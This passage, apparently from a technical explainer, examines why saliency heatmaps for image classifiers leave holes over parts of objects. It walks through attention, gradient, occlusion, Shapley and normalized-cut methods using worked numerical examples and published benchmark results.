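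The sigmoid is also open to a theoretical objection, because the classifier mixed its tokens with the softmax weights, and in the example 83% of that mixture came from the wall. Leem and Seo argue that their map remains faithful because switching functions changes the gradient by a factor close to 1, provided that attention scores vary smoothly. For a patch with softmax weight S and sigmoid value G, this factor is S(1 − S) / (G(1 − G)). In the example it is about 8 for the wall and 0.2 for the chest. The smoothness assumption fails where attention has a peak, which is the case the method is meant to repair.

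A softmax peak typically appears as a small bright spot on a plain part of the image, and it shrinks when sigmoid replaces softmax with everything else unchanged. If the raw score of the dark chest is close to that of its neighbours, softmax has widened the difference between them. This test identifies the source of the contrast but does not show that the chest mattered, because the head may still have used very little information from the chest.

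### Unstable gradients

Methods that use gradients can make holes because a gradient describes only a very small change to the image, and it can be quite different for an almost identical image. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, trace part of this instability to the structure of transformer layers. They write each layer as a linear operation L, which itself depends on the input X, plus a constant B:

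F(X) = L(X) X + B

By the product rule, the derivative has two terms:

derivative of F = L(X) + (derivative of L(X)) X

The first term, the effective transformation, is what the layer does to this input. The second term, the operator variation, is how that operation would change if the input changed slightly.

The second term can dominate even when the layer multiplies its input by a nearly constant factor. Suppose a layer multiplies a single input number x by L(x) = 0.5 + 0.01 sin(100x), with the angle in radians. L stays between 0.49 and 0.51, so the layer roughly halves its input. But the slope of L is cos(100x), which varies between −1 and 1. Near x = 1, the full derivative, L(x) + x·L′(x), therefore varies between about −0.5 and 1.5, and a change of about 0.03 in x can take it from one extreme to the other. If the method sets negative values to zero, the same location can be bright in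 the heatmap of one image and a hole in the heatmap of an almost identical image.

DAVE leaves out the second term in every layer. In an attention layer, it treats the attention weights as fixed and follows only the contents that they mix. If the dog's chest matters mainly because it makes the class token draw more heavily on the head, that influence passes through the attention weights, so the effective transformation for this image does not include it.

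The method then averages over slightly altered versions of the image:

1. It flips the image horizontally half the time, rotates it by up to 20 degrees, shifts it by up to a tenth of its width and height, and adds noise.
2. It computes the effective transformation for the target class on the altered image.
3. It reverses the flip, rotation and shift, so that the result lines up with the original image.
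4. After 50 repetitions, it averages the results and multiplies them by the original pixel values.

The averaging restores some of what the first step discarded, because the attention weights differ from one altered image to the next. The final multiplication by the pixel values can create new gaps. Many classifiers first subtract an average colour from the image, so pixels of that colour have values near zero and get scores near zero, however strongly the logit depends on them.

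Wróbel and colleagues tested DAVE on four vision transformers with the grid pointing game and by measuring the share of positive scores that falls inside the box around the object. The table shows the percentages for DAVE and for the best of six other methods in each case.

| Classifier | Grid game, DAVE | Grid game, best other | Inside box, DAVE | Inside box, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 60.2 | 58.4 | 78.6 | 80.8 |
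| DeiT-B | 63.5 | 55.5 | 82.2 | 79.6 |
| DeiT-III-B | 65.8 | 53.8 | 82.4 | 81.9 |
| DINO-B | 51.3 | 50.0 | 83.4 | 82.3 |

DAVE did best in every comparison except the box measure on ViT-B, where Chefer and colleagues' method did better. When the researchers deleted pixels from ViT-B and DeiT-III-B's input images, starting with the lowest-scored, the target class's probability also fell most slowly with DAVE's ranking. None of these tests measures holes directly, and a map with a gap over the dog's chest can still get a perfect score on the box measure, as it can in the grid game.

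### The shift test

One can check for instability by shifting the image a few pixels, making the heatmap again, shifting the heatmap back, and comparing it with the first one. Wróbel and colleagues did something similar with a rotation of 5 degrees, a horizontal shift of 20 pixels and a vertical shift of 8. In their example, DAVE highlighted the same features before and after, while two other methods, AttnLRP and LeGrad, did not. DAVE has an advantage in this comparison because it already averages over shifts and rotations, so its consistency is not independent evidence that its maps are faithful.

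If a vision transformer uses 16-pixel patches, shifting the image by 16 pixels moves the contents of each patch into the next one, so the dog is still cut up in the same way. Shifting it by 8 pixels moves the cuts to the middle of the old patches, which is more likely to expose a fault that depends on the patch grid.

The hole can then behave in several ways:

- If it stays on the dog's chest as the dog moves, small accidents of position did not cause it. It may still come from a stable fault in the method, such as the multiplication by pixel values.
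- If it stays at the same place in the frame while the dog moves, the patch grid or the position vectors are a likely cause.
- If it appears and disappears with shifts of a few pixels, the score at that location is unstable.

The comparison is useful only if the dog logit stays nearly the same, because otherwise the classifier may have changed what it relied on. Wróbel and colleagues measured how much class probabilities changed when they rotated images, and chose a range of 20 degrees in either direction because the changes there were small. Even if the logit is steady, the classifier might use the chest at one position and the ears at another, in which case both heatmaps would be correct even though the hole moved.

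### Patch grids and background tokens

Pixel-level heatmaps often show a regular pattern of squares. A vision transformer uses the same weights to convert every patch into a token, and a method that carries a gradient back to the pixels multiplies by those weights in every patch. A similar light and dark pattern can therefore repeat across the whole image, including the dog. Gaps exactly one patch apart, or straight edges at multiples of 16 pixels, are signs of this fault, and they stay in place when the image moves.

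DAVE's shifts reach about 22 pixels in each direction, more than the width of a patch. When the method moves the maps back and averages them, the grid lines fall in different places and largely cancel. Wróbel and colleagues also applied DAVE to transformers redesigned to be explainable. In the grid pointing game, DAVE scored 4.3 points higher than the built-in explanation for an ordinary model, but only 0.8 points higher for one that begins with convolutional layers. The difference fits the idea that converting images into patches causes part of the problem, although the second model's built-in explanation was already better and had less room to improve.

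A few very bright patches in an empty sky or on a bare wall may have a different cause. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues showed in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2024) that many vision transformers develop tokens with unusually large values, mostly in background areas with little information. The model uses these tokens more for internal computation than to represent the image at their position. The paper's remedy is to add "register" tokens to the sequence, which belong to no patch and which the model can use for this computation instead. The outliers then disappear from the patch tokens, and the attention maps become smoother.

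The class token may really draw on an outlier token, so a bright spot over that token's patch can be correct, but it doesn't show that the model used the sky in that patch as evidence. Computing the length of each token's vector helps identify the cause. If the bright patches have far longer vectors than the rest, outlier tokens are the probable cause. If their lengths are ordinary, the softmax peak that Leem and Seo describe is more likely.

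Outlier tokens probably do not explain the holes that Mencattini and colleagues measured, because their version of DINOv2 has four register tokens, which they discarded before training the autoencoders.

### Occlusion cells that cut through an object

Perturbation methods avoid attention weights and gradients, but they need to decide which parts of the image to hide together. RISE, a widely used method, lays a grid over the image and hides cells at random. It runs the classifier on thousands of these masked images and scores each pixel by the average confidence in the target class, counting only the images in which the pixel was visible:

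score of a pixel = (1 / (N × p)) × sum over masks of (confidence × visibility of the pixel)

N is the number of masks and p is the chance that a cell is visible.

*Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) describes a fault in this approach called feature slicing. If the edge of a cell cuts through an important feature, each half is harder to recognise alone, and the two halves are seldom visible together. If each cell is visible with probability p = 0.125, an object inside one cell is visible in about 125 of 1,000 masks. An object split between two cells is fully visible in only about 16, if the method chooses cells independently.

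Sakowicz demonstrated this on a picture of several goldfish, using irregular cells instead of a square grid. When each fish had its own cell, the map showed which one the classifier recognised most confidently. Sakowicz then added a cell boundary across that fish. Its score fell, and the second-brightest fish became the brightest. After another boundary cut through the second fish, the brightest area moved back to a piece of the first. The picture and the classifier stayed the same throughout, but on a common colour scale the last map seemed to contain nothing important.

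Adding more masks does not fix feature slicing if the boundaries stay in the same place. RISE reduces slicing by shifting the grid at random for each mask, and Sakowicz's modified method, VRISE, uses many different sets of irregular cells. VRISE maps from repeated runs differed greatly with a single set of cells, but were almost as consistent as RISE maps with more than about 100 sets. Researchers can check for slicing by repeating the whole procedure with the boundaries in other places. If a hole in the map moves with the boundaries, slicing caused it.

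Random masks can also create stray spots. If a patch of grass happens to be visible whenever the classifier recognises the fish, the heatmap marks the grass as important too. Sakowicz calls this saliency misattribution and notes that it diminishes as the number of masks grows. A spot that fades with more masks is therefore probably a sampling accident. Adding masks does not remove a hole caused by slicing.

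### Rescaling and thresholds

By the time a method has a score for every patch, the dog's chest may have a perfectly reasonable value and still end up dark in the picture. Suppose the scores are 5.0 for an outlier on the wall, 0.9 for the dog's head, 0.8 for its back, 0.5 for its chest and 0 for the floor. Dividing by the maximum and then applying a threshold of 0.2 removes the whole dog:

| Patch | Score | Divided by 5.0 | Above 0.2? | Without the outlier, divided by 0.9 | Above 0.2? |
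|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 5.0 | 1 | Yes | – | – |
| Head | 0.9 | 0.18 | No | 1 | Yes |
| Back | 0.8 | 0.16 | No | 0.89 | Yes |
| Chest | 0.5 | 0.10 | No | 0.56 | Yes |
| Floor | 0 | 0 | No | 0 | No |

The dog's scores are identical in both cases, and only the wall has changed. Raising the threshold can also make a hole without any outlier. In the last case, raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 removes the chest but keeps the head and back.

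Softmax peaks also affect comparisons between methods. Leem and Seo rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 and marked the area above 0.5. A single softmax peak in another method's map would push much of the object below 0.5, so part of the difference in coverage may come from the rescaling. Chefer and colleagues' method could have ranked an object's patches correctly and still left most of them unmarked.

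Some methods have a built-in threshold. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) proposes RFEM, a variant of attention rollout that combines the layers separately for each attention head. For each head, RFEM sets values at least K standard deviations above the mean to 1 and all others to 0. It then adds up the heads, giving more weight to those with a higher maximum.

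The threshold adapts to each attention head, but an outlier raises it by increasing both the mean and the standard deviation. With the five scores above and K = 0.5, the threshold is 2.34 and only the wall remains. Without the wall, the threshold falls to 0.725, and the head and back remain. The chest gets zero in both cases, so the finished map can't show that the chest scored more than half as much as the head.

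Ayyar and colleagues argue that filtering removes noise and keeps heads with flat, uninformative maps from diluting the strong ones. On photographs of Mexican buildings, their method scored slightly better than plain rollout when they restored pixels in order of importance (0.867 versus 0.848, higher is better) and when they deleted them (0.323 versus 0.345, lower is better). The results varied considerably between images, and the average can improve even if the filter removes some patches that matter.

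Holes from rescaling and thresholds are the easiest to detect, because the original scores still exist. One can print the scores, or limit the colour scale so that the few highest values share one colour, and see whether the hole fills. It is best to keep the full-scale map as well, because an extreme score is sometimes correct. For example, if the classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them, the user needs to see the very bright background.

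### What smoothing can hide

Averaging neighbouring scores, or scores from shifted images, makes many of these faults less visible, but it also obscures holes that are not faults. Suppose the classifier ignores the dog's chest, and a faithful map scores that patch 0 and each of the eight patches around it 0.9. Replacing every score with the average of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood raises the chest to 0.8. Averaging also turns a lone outlier of 5.0 into a block of nine patches at 0.56, which looks more like an object than the single patch did.

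Spatial-SAE can have a similar problem. It estimates the smooth features on the chest from the 12 surrounding patches, without using the chest's own token. A smooth feature can therefore fill the chest because the surrounding patches have it, and the local part can't remove it because it uses a separate set of features. Attention has already mixed some information about the chest into the neighbouring tokens, but the map is still partly a prediction from the surroundings.

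Mencattini and colleagues found that stronger smoothing can make the features match the labelled classes less well. When they raised the smoothing penalty, μ, from 0.01 to 0.1 in a simpler version of Spatial-SAE, coherence rose by a median of 16.0 points, but the match with the labelled classes fell by a median of 43.1 points. Both changes occurred in all 14 comparisons. The researchers used a much weaker penalty, 0.001, for their main results. Even at that setting, the loss of information was greatest in fine detail, which would include a narrow but genuine gap such as the one left by a dog's collar.

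DAVE's averaging raises a different problem because it may fill gaps that reflect how the classifier used the image. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that the grid patterns it suppresses contribute to the model's behaviour. They remove the patterns because they are much the same for every image and explain little about an individual prediction. But the classifier computed its logit from one image, cut into patches in one particular way. If a patch edge divided the dog's muzzle and the classifier made less use of the muzzle as a result, the unsmoothed map could show that loss, while the average over 50 altered images would largely restore the muzzle.

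## Gaps that reflect what the model uses

A heatmap method with no artefacts of its own could still leave the dog's chest dark, because a classifier does not have to use the whole animal. *MinMaxCAM* (2021) explains that a network trained only on image labels learns the features that tell the classes apart, so a map of those features covers less than the object. If the dog's head already separates dogs from every other class, learning to use the chest too would barely reduce the training error.

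### The parts that separate the classes

Ordinary class activation maps for a bird species often don't highlight the features that distinguish it, such as the beak. In *Finer-CAM*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared two blue birds, the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala, which differ mainly in the colour of their wings. Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the body, and its maps for the two species were nearly identical. The blue body raises both logits, as does the fur shared by the dog and the cat.

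To find the wings, Zhang and colleagues subtract shared evidence, as CASE does, by explaining a difference between logits. For a target class c and a similar class d, the weight of each channel k becomes

w_k = w_k(c) − γ × w_k(d)

With γ = 0 this is Grad-CAM, and a larger γ removes more of what the two species share. The researchers used γ = 0.6 and averaged over the three most similar classes. They masked the brightest 5% of pixels and measured how much further the target's probability fell than that of the most similar class. On a dataset of 525 bird species, the difference was 0.174 with Grad-CAM and 0.192 with the new weights, a modest gain.

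As with CASE, a dark body in the resulting map doesn't mean that the classifier ignores the body.

### Forcing the map to cover the object

An early problem in weakly supervised localisation was that heatmaps highlighted only small, discriminative parts of an object. Researchers in this field try to find objects with networks trained only on image labels, because drawing boxes and outlines by hand is expensive. Many started from class activation mapping (CAM), the 2016 method that Grad-CAM generalises, and treated its focus on a few parts as a fault to fix.

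One remedy was to train a network with the strongest evidence hidden, so that it had to use other evidence. In *Two-Phase Learning for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2017) trained a network and made its heatmaps, then trained a second network while blocking every location that had scored above 60% of the first map's maximum. Merging the two maps covered more of each object, but a third round made localisation worse. Training a segmentation system on the merged maps raised its average overlap with hand-drawn outlines from 50.7% to 53.1%.

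The merged map is better for finding dogs, but it has a flaw as an explanation because the second network learned under different conditions. If the second network highlights the chest, that shows a network can recognise dogs by their chests, but not that the first network did.

Later methods dropped random regions or changed the training in other ways, and reported large gains. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) found that much of this progress was illusory. Researchers had used hand-drawn boxes to different extents when choosing each method's settings, including the threshold that turns a map into a box. When the boxes were used equally for all methods, the five later ones brought no major improvement over CAM. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces a re-evaluation in which CAM averages 61.2 across three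 datasets and three networks, and the five others score between 59.2 and 60.9.

Choe and colleagues also showed why image labels alone can't determine an object's outline. Photographs of ducks contain water more often than they show feet, so water can be better evidence for the label "duck" than feet are. Suppose a patch of water makes "duck" 60% likely and a patch showing feet makes it 40% likely. Any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water, so even a perfect map of the evidence would not outline the duck correctly.

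Researchers are still working on heatmaps that cover more of the object. *CAM Back Again* (2024) re-examines the original CAM method with modern convolutional networks, and *Region-CAM* (2025) reports better localisation than Grad-CAM and two of its variants at every threshold.

### When either part is enough

A part can also be dark because the classifier has a substitute for it. Suppose we cover a dog's head, its chest or both, leave the rest of the photograph alone, and record the probability of "dog":

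| Visible | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|
| Head and chest | 0.95 |
| Head only | 0.94 |
| Chest only | 0.90 |
| Neither | 0.20 |

Hiding the chest lowers the classifier's confidence from 0.95 to 0.94, a drop of 0.01, so a method that hides one part at a time leaves the chest dark in the heatmap. Hiding the head lowers confidence by only 0.05, but hiding both lowers it by 0.75, so the two parts together account for most of the classifier's confidence.

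Hiding the chest lowers the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by only 0.19, while hiding both parts lowers them by 4.33. The small loss is therefore not just an effect of the probability scale, which flattens near 1. With probabilities such as 0.999, this check is worth making before calling two parts redundant.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with substitutes by averaging a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. Two parts allow two orders:

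| Order | Gain from the head | Gain from the chest |
|---|---|---|
| Head first | 0.94 − 0.20 = 0.74 | 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01 |
| Chest first | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 |
| Average | 0.395 | 0.355 |

The averages add up to 0.75, which is the whole rise from 0.20 to 0.95. On a heatmap of Shapley values, the chest would be almost as bright as the head.

The three numbers for the chest measure different things. Hiding only the chest in this photograph lowers the classifier's score by 0.01. Showing the chest when the head is hidden raises the score by 0.70. The chest's share of the credit is 0.355 when both orders count equally, but hiding the chest never lowers the score by that amount. A user who wants to know whether a scarf over the chest would change the answer needs the 0.01, but that number would mislead someone who wants to know what the classifier can recognise a dog by.

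With 196 patches there are too many orders to try, so practical methods estimate Shapley values from a sample or train a second network to predict them.

### How ViT-CX handles substitutes

Xie, Li and colleagues designed *ViT-CX* (2023) for vision transformers partly because, in these models, any one of several small image regions is often enough for the correct prediction. They call this "causal overdetermination".

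The method makes its masks from the patch tokens, each of which has 768 numbers in the base model. It takes the number at the same position in every token to form a map, then enlarges and rescales that map into a mask. Merging similar masks leaves 63 per image on average. As in RISE, the method then adds up, for each pixel, the class scores of the masks that keep it visible.

If nearly every mask leaves enough evidence for "dog", nearly every score is close to 1, and a pixel's total mostly reflects how many masks include it. In the base model, the average score was above 0.9 for 20.95% of the images in ImageNet's validation set. The remedy is to divide each pixel's total by the number of masks that include it, or by the sum of its mask values when the masks are partly transparent.

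The four cases of the dog example can stand in for four masks. The wall behind the dog is visible in all of them, while the head and the chest are each visible in two:

| Patch | Sum of scores | Masks that include it | Sum divided by masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 2.99 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Head | 1.89 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Chest | 1.85 | 2 | 0.93 |

Before the division, the wall is the brightest patch. Afterwards, the head and chest are both bright, because each sometimes appears without the other and still produces a high score.

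The correction made a large difference in tests on another transformer, DeiT-B. When Xie and colleagues deleted pixels starting with the brightest, the area under the class-score curve (lower is better) was 0.211 with the division and 0.303 without it. The brightest pixel fell inside a hand-drawn box around the object in 87% of images with the division and 74% without it.

### Joint evidence and alternative evidence

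How often a classifier has substitutes depends on its design and training. Jiang, Khorram and Li measured this on 5,000 ImageNet images in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2024). They divided each image into 49 patches and searched for minimal sufficient sets. A set of patches is sufficient if the classifier keeps at least 90% of its original confidence when everything else is blurred, and minimal if removing any patch would lower the confidence below that level.

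They then removed patches from each set one at a time and counted the smaller sets that kept at least half of the original confidence. A high count means the classifier builds its answer jointly from many patches, so losing one only weakens the answer. Jiang and colleagues call such a classifier compositional. They call a classifier disjunctive if any of several small sets is enough, but each set fails quickly when it loses a patch.

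| Network | Sufficient sets per image | Patches per set | Smaller sets with at least half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 (older convolutional) | 6.93 | 7.17 | 330 |
| ResNet50-C2 (newer convolutional) | 11.01 | 5.94 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional, with design ideas from transformers) | 10.28 | 6.14 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.90 | 8.01 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 8.95 | 7.72 | 2,408 |
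| DeiT-S, taught by a convolutional network | 10.22 | 5.77 | 468 |

The transformers in the table are compositional, except for the one that learned from a convolutional network. But attention does not fully explain the division, since ConvNeXt has no attention and also has a high count. VGG19 is also an awkward case because it has a low count but fewer alternative sets than Swin-T.

Larger sets have more subsets to count, which favours networks such as Swin-T. Comparing two versions of ConvNeXt avoids this problem because both had 9.31 sufficient sets per image and about 6.5 patches per set. The count was 3,090 for the version with layer normalisation, which rescales activations across channels, and 673 for the version with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel separately. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few very active channels dominate the prediction,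 so losing the patch that activates them harms the prediction more.

Large gaps are unsurprising given these figures. Six patches out of 49 are about 12% of the image, so a map of one sufficient set would leave most of a large dog dark. A test that hides only the chest may fail to show that a disjunctive network uses it, because another sufficient set is still visible. In a compositional network, hiding a part that the classifier uses is more likely to lower its confidence a little. Jiang and colleagues stress that these are trends across thousands of images and that any of the networks may behave either way on a single photograph.

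### What one score per location cannot show

The simplest forms of joint and alternative evidence are the logical operations AND and OR. AND is true only if both inputs are true, while OR needs just one. Suppose both inputs are true, and hiding an input counts as making it false:

| Rule | Loss from hiding one input | Output with one input alone | Shapley value of each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
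| OR | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The Shapley values are identical, although one rule needs both inputs and the other needs only one. Telling the rules apart takes a score for the pair:

interaction = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

This is +1 for AND and −1 for OR. For the dog's head and chest it is 0.95 − 0.94 − 0.90 + 0.20 = −0.69, so the two parts are mostly substitutes.

In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) tested 14 methods on rules of this kind. They built 21 artificial datasets from AND, OR and XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. Most of the datasets contained inputs with no effect on the answer. The researchers trained small convolutional networks and transformers, and based their main results on the models that reached 100% accuracy. Because they knew the rule behind every label, they could list the inputs needed for each answer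 and check whether a method scored any of them below an irrelevant input.

Every method made this mistake, and none was fully reliable in any of the scenarios. Averaged over the datasets, with both answers counting equally, the share of samples with such an error was:

- 26% for integrated gradients, the best result
- 45% for KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values
- 46% for Grad-CAM
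- 48% for attention
- 53% for a version of relevance propagation for transformers, the worst result

Many methods had more trouble when an answer needed several inputs together than when any one of several was enough. Grad-CAM tended to have more trouble when any one was enough. All the methods had difficulty with XOR.

KernelSHAP's result is a reason not to treat Shapley values as a complete solution. Schwenke and Atzmueller suspect that the networks' numerical outputs caused it. A network can give the right answer every time even though irrelevant inputs slightly change its numerical output, and KernelSHAP may pick up those changes. This also weakens the test somewhat, because the rule shows what is needed to solve the task but not exactly how the network solved it.

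The study included no images, so its error rates should not be applied to photographs. The researchers expect image classes to resemble combinations of AND and OR, in which several parts together form a pattern and any one of several patterns is enough for the class. KernelSHAP did comparatively well on datasets that combined the two operations.

### Finding out whose gap it is

A tester can run the classifier to check whether the dark chest in a dog's heatmap reflects what the model uses. The tester should record the target logit, or the probability if it is not close to 1, for the same class throughout.

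1. Hide the dark region alone and compare the score with that of the untouched image.
2. Hide the bright region alone, then hide both regions, and compare those two scores.
3. Show the dark region alone, with everything else hidden, including the background.

Here are possible results for three classifiers that all give the untouched photograph 0.95 and all have a heatmap with a bright head and a dark chest:

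| Classifier | Chest hidden | Head hidden | Both hidden | Chest alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

Classifier A loses almost half its confidence without the chest, even though the head is still visible. The heatmap leaves out something the classifier depends on, so the gap is an error in the explanation. The low score for the chest alone doesn't change this, because the classifier may need the chest and head together.

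Classifier B can use either the head or the chest, so hiding the chest barely changes its prediction while the head is visible, but changes it a great deal once the head is hidden. The gap over the chest is correct if the heatmap is meant to show how much hiding each part on its own would weaken this prediction, but it is an error if the heatmap is meant to show all the evidence the classifier can use.

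The gap over the chest is accurate because classifier C does not use the chest in this photograph. The chest makes no difference to the classifier's confidence, whether or not the head is present, and the chest alone produces almost no confidence.

If hiding both regions leaves the score high, the classifier is using evidence elsewhere, perhaps the legs or a lead. The chest could be one of three substitutes, so the tester should keep hiding likely parts until the score falls, and then uncover the chest. If the chest alone scores low but restores the score when the background is visible, the classifier uses the two together. If hiding the chest raises the score, the chest counts against "dog".

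For a contrastive map such as Finer-CAM's, the right quantity to record is the difference between the logits of the two classes being compared. Hiding a bird's blue body might lower both species' logits equally. The difference would then stay the same, so a dark body in the map would be correct.

A small change is hard to interpret without a comparison, because any covering alters the picture. Hiding a piece of background of the same size and shape gives a rough idea of how much the covering itself matters. The outline of the covering can also reveal the object. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, a mask blacked out a goldfish, leaving a black area in the shape of a fish with the surroundings still visible, and the classifier still gave "goldfish" a probability of 0.973. When the researchers added random noise to the black area, the probability fell to 0.005. A tester who had used only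 the black mask would have concluded that the classification didn't depend on the fish. Testers should therefore repeat each step with at least one other filling and with a covering that doesn't follow the object's outline.

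## Objects split along colour and texture boundaries

Scoring patches one at a time tends to leave holes, as it did in the sparse-autoencoder maps, so many methods group similar pixels or patches and treat each group as a unit. Grouping can fill a hole in a plain area of an object. But when two parts of an object look different, the method may put them in separate groups and leave one dark, as R-Cut's grouping step did with the brown desktop and the black drawer.

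### Superpixels

The simplest groups are superpixels, small connected regions of similar colour. LIME, a widely used perturbation method from 2016, hides whole superpixels in random combinations and fits a linear model that gives each superpixel a weight. All the pixels in a superpixel get the same weight, so no hole can be smaller than a superpixel.

Pan and Jiang (2016), in *A Deep Learning Based Fast Image Saliency Detection Algorithm*, used superpixels to repair heatmaps after computing them. They altered an image in a few small steps to lower the network's score for the image's class while keeping the other scores near their original values. The difference between the original and the altered image was the raw map, which often had background noise, blurred edges and small holes. They then divided the image into 100 superpixels and replaced each pixel's value in the map with the average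 for its superpixel.

Suppose the top of a desk is one superpixel in which 90% of the pixels score 0.8 and the rest are a hole with a score of 0. Averaging gives the whole desktop 0.72, and the hole disappears. If the drawer is a separate superpixel with an average of 0.1, all of it gets 0.1, and the map has a sharp break along the colour boundary between the two.

Pan and Jiang also multiplied the result by a map that favours colours unlike the rest of the image. They kept the multiplier above a minimum because such low-level features contain many errors and could erase correct parts of an object. Their aim was to find objects. The step is harder to justify for an explanation, because it would darken a dog's chest that matched the carpet even if the classifier relied heavily on the chest.

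### How a normalized cut divides an image

Grouping patches by their tokens can join parts of different colours, provided the network represents those parts in similar ways. One way to form the groups is the normalized cut, which Shi and Malik introduced in 1997. It gives every pair of patches a link whose strength is their similarity, and looks for the division into two groups, I and J, with the lowest cost:

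Ncut(I, J) = cut(I, J) / total(I) + cut(I, J) / total(J)

Here cut(I, J) is the sum of the links between the two groups, and total(I) adds up the links from each patch in I to all patches in both groups. Dividing by the totals makes the method less likely to cut off one or two stray patches, because a small group has a small total.

An invented example has two desktop patches, two drawer patches and two wall patches. The similarity is 0.9 within each pair, 0.2 between desktop and drawer, 0.3 between drawer and wall, and 0.1 between desktop and wall. Each desktop patch's links to the other five patches add up to 0.9 + 2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.5, so the desktop's total is 3.0. Separating the desktop from the other four patches breaks four links of 0.2 and four of 0.1, which add up to 1.2.

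| Part cut off | Links broken | Total for the part | Total for the rest | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7.2 | 0.567 |
| Wall | 1.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 0.706 |
| Drawer | 2.0 | 3.8 | 6.4 | 0.839 |

The division with the lowest cut value separates the desktop from everything else, which splits the desk and groups the drawer with the wall. If we raise the similarity between the desktop and the drawer to 0.5, the cut value is 0.857 for separating the desktop and 0.645 for separating the wall, so the desk stays whole. The formula contains no information about what a desk is, so the result depends on whether the drawer is more similar to the desktop or the wall.

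Some methods first apply a threshold, keeping only the stronger links and setting them all to 1. With the original similarities, a threshold of 0.25 removes every link between the desktop and the other patches, so separating it cuts no links. With the desktop–drawer similarity at 0.5, the same threshold sets both that link and the drawer–wall link of 0.3 to 1. Separating the desktop then cuts the same total link weight as separating the wall, so the link weights are no longer a reason to keep the desk whole.

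Six patches allow only 31 divisions, but 196 patches allow far too many to try. The usual shortcut is to give each patch a number, y, and solve

(K − e) y = λ K y

where e is the table of links and K holds each patch's total. The solution with the smallest λ gives every patch the same number and is useless. The solution with the second-smallest λ, called the second eigenvector, gives similar numbers to strongly linked patches. A cut-off, such as the average of the numbers, then divides the patches into two groups. For the example without a threshold, scaled so that the desktop is 1, the numbers are:

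| Desktop–drawer similarity | Desktop | Drawer | Wall | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | −0.20 | −0.66 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.26 | −1.62 | −0.12 |

The drawer is below the average when the similarity is 0.2 and above it when the similarity is 0.5, which matches the costs.

### How R-Cut makes a heatmap

R-Cut (preprint 2023, published in *Sensors* in 2024) puts a class-weighting stage before the normalized cut. The first three steps below do the weighting, and the rest make the cut.

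1. The method turns the last layer's patch tokens into masks much as ViT-CX does, one for each of the 768 positions in a token.
2. It multiplies the image by each mask, runs the classifier on the 768 results, and gives each mask a weight according to how closely the output resembles the output for the original image.
3. It multiplies each number in every token by the weight of the corresponding mask.
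4. It links two patches if the cosine similarity of their weighted tokens is at least 0.05. Every link has a strength of 1.
5. It computes the second eigenvector of this graph and treats the patches at or above the average as the object.
6. It sets all other patches to zero, enlarges the grid and lays it over the image.

Niu and colleagues name the heavy computation as the main limitation, which is unsurprising with 768 extra runs for each image.

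The colours in the finished heatmap show eigenvector values, not contributions to the logit. In the example with a similarity of 0.5, the desktop would look much brighter than the drawer (1.00 compared with 0.26) because its tokens are less like the wall's. This difference doesn't show that the desktop contributed more to the "desk" logit.

### R-Cut's results

Niu and colleagues tested R-Cut on ImageNet and on LRN, their own set of 34,488 driving photographs. LRN has ten classes, each a spoken warning such as "Watch out for the pedestrian ahead right", so the same pedestrian can belong to different classes depending on where they are in the picture.

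The researchers used three tests:

- The pointing test gives the percentage of images in which the heatmap's brightest point is inside a hand-drawn box around the object.
- The box test draws the smallest rectangle around everything above a threshold of 0.2, so it can't detect holes, and measures its overlap with the hand-drawn box.
- The masking test hides between 10% and 90% of the pixels and records the average change in the classifier's confidence. The change should be large when the brightest pixels go first and small when the darkest go first.

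In each cell below, the ImageNet result comes first and the driving result second. The pointing and box results are for heatmaps of the true class.

| Method | Pointing | Box overlap | Brightest hidden first (higher is better) | Darkest hidden first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 59.21 / 33.56 | 46.37 / 24.11 | 45.57 / 33.16 | 24.36 / 31.30 |
| Attention rollout | 70.33 / 41.78 | 52.91 / 32.55 | 53.31 / 37.92 | 21.01 / 35.42 |
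| Grad-CAM | 74.05 / 53.22 | 53.14 / 46.67 | 52.23 / 42.53 | 26.42 / 29.71 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 77.73 / 52.33 | 54.29 / 47.00 | 53.47 / 44.39 | 16.91 / 20.38 |
| R-Cut | 80.09 / 74.89 | 58.79 / 52.56 | 56.91 / 50.12 | 15.69 / 18.76 |

R-Cut did best in every column and also with heatmaps for the predicted class, where it scored 77.11 for pointing and 57.50 for box overlap on ImageNet, and 73.00 and 50.90 on the driving photographs.

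Niu and colleagues ran the stages separately to see what each contributed. The weighting alone left the dog's chest dark, and the cut alone split the desk.

| Version | Pointing | Box overlap | Brightest hidden first | Darkest hidden first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting only | 78.15 / 74.22 | 55.27 / 49.33 | 54.44 / 48.53 | 17.72 / 19.92 |
| Cut only | 77.11 / 73.88 | 52.46 / 35.33 | 54.37 / 47.82 | 19.86 / 21.40 |
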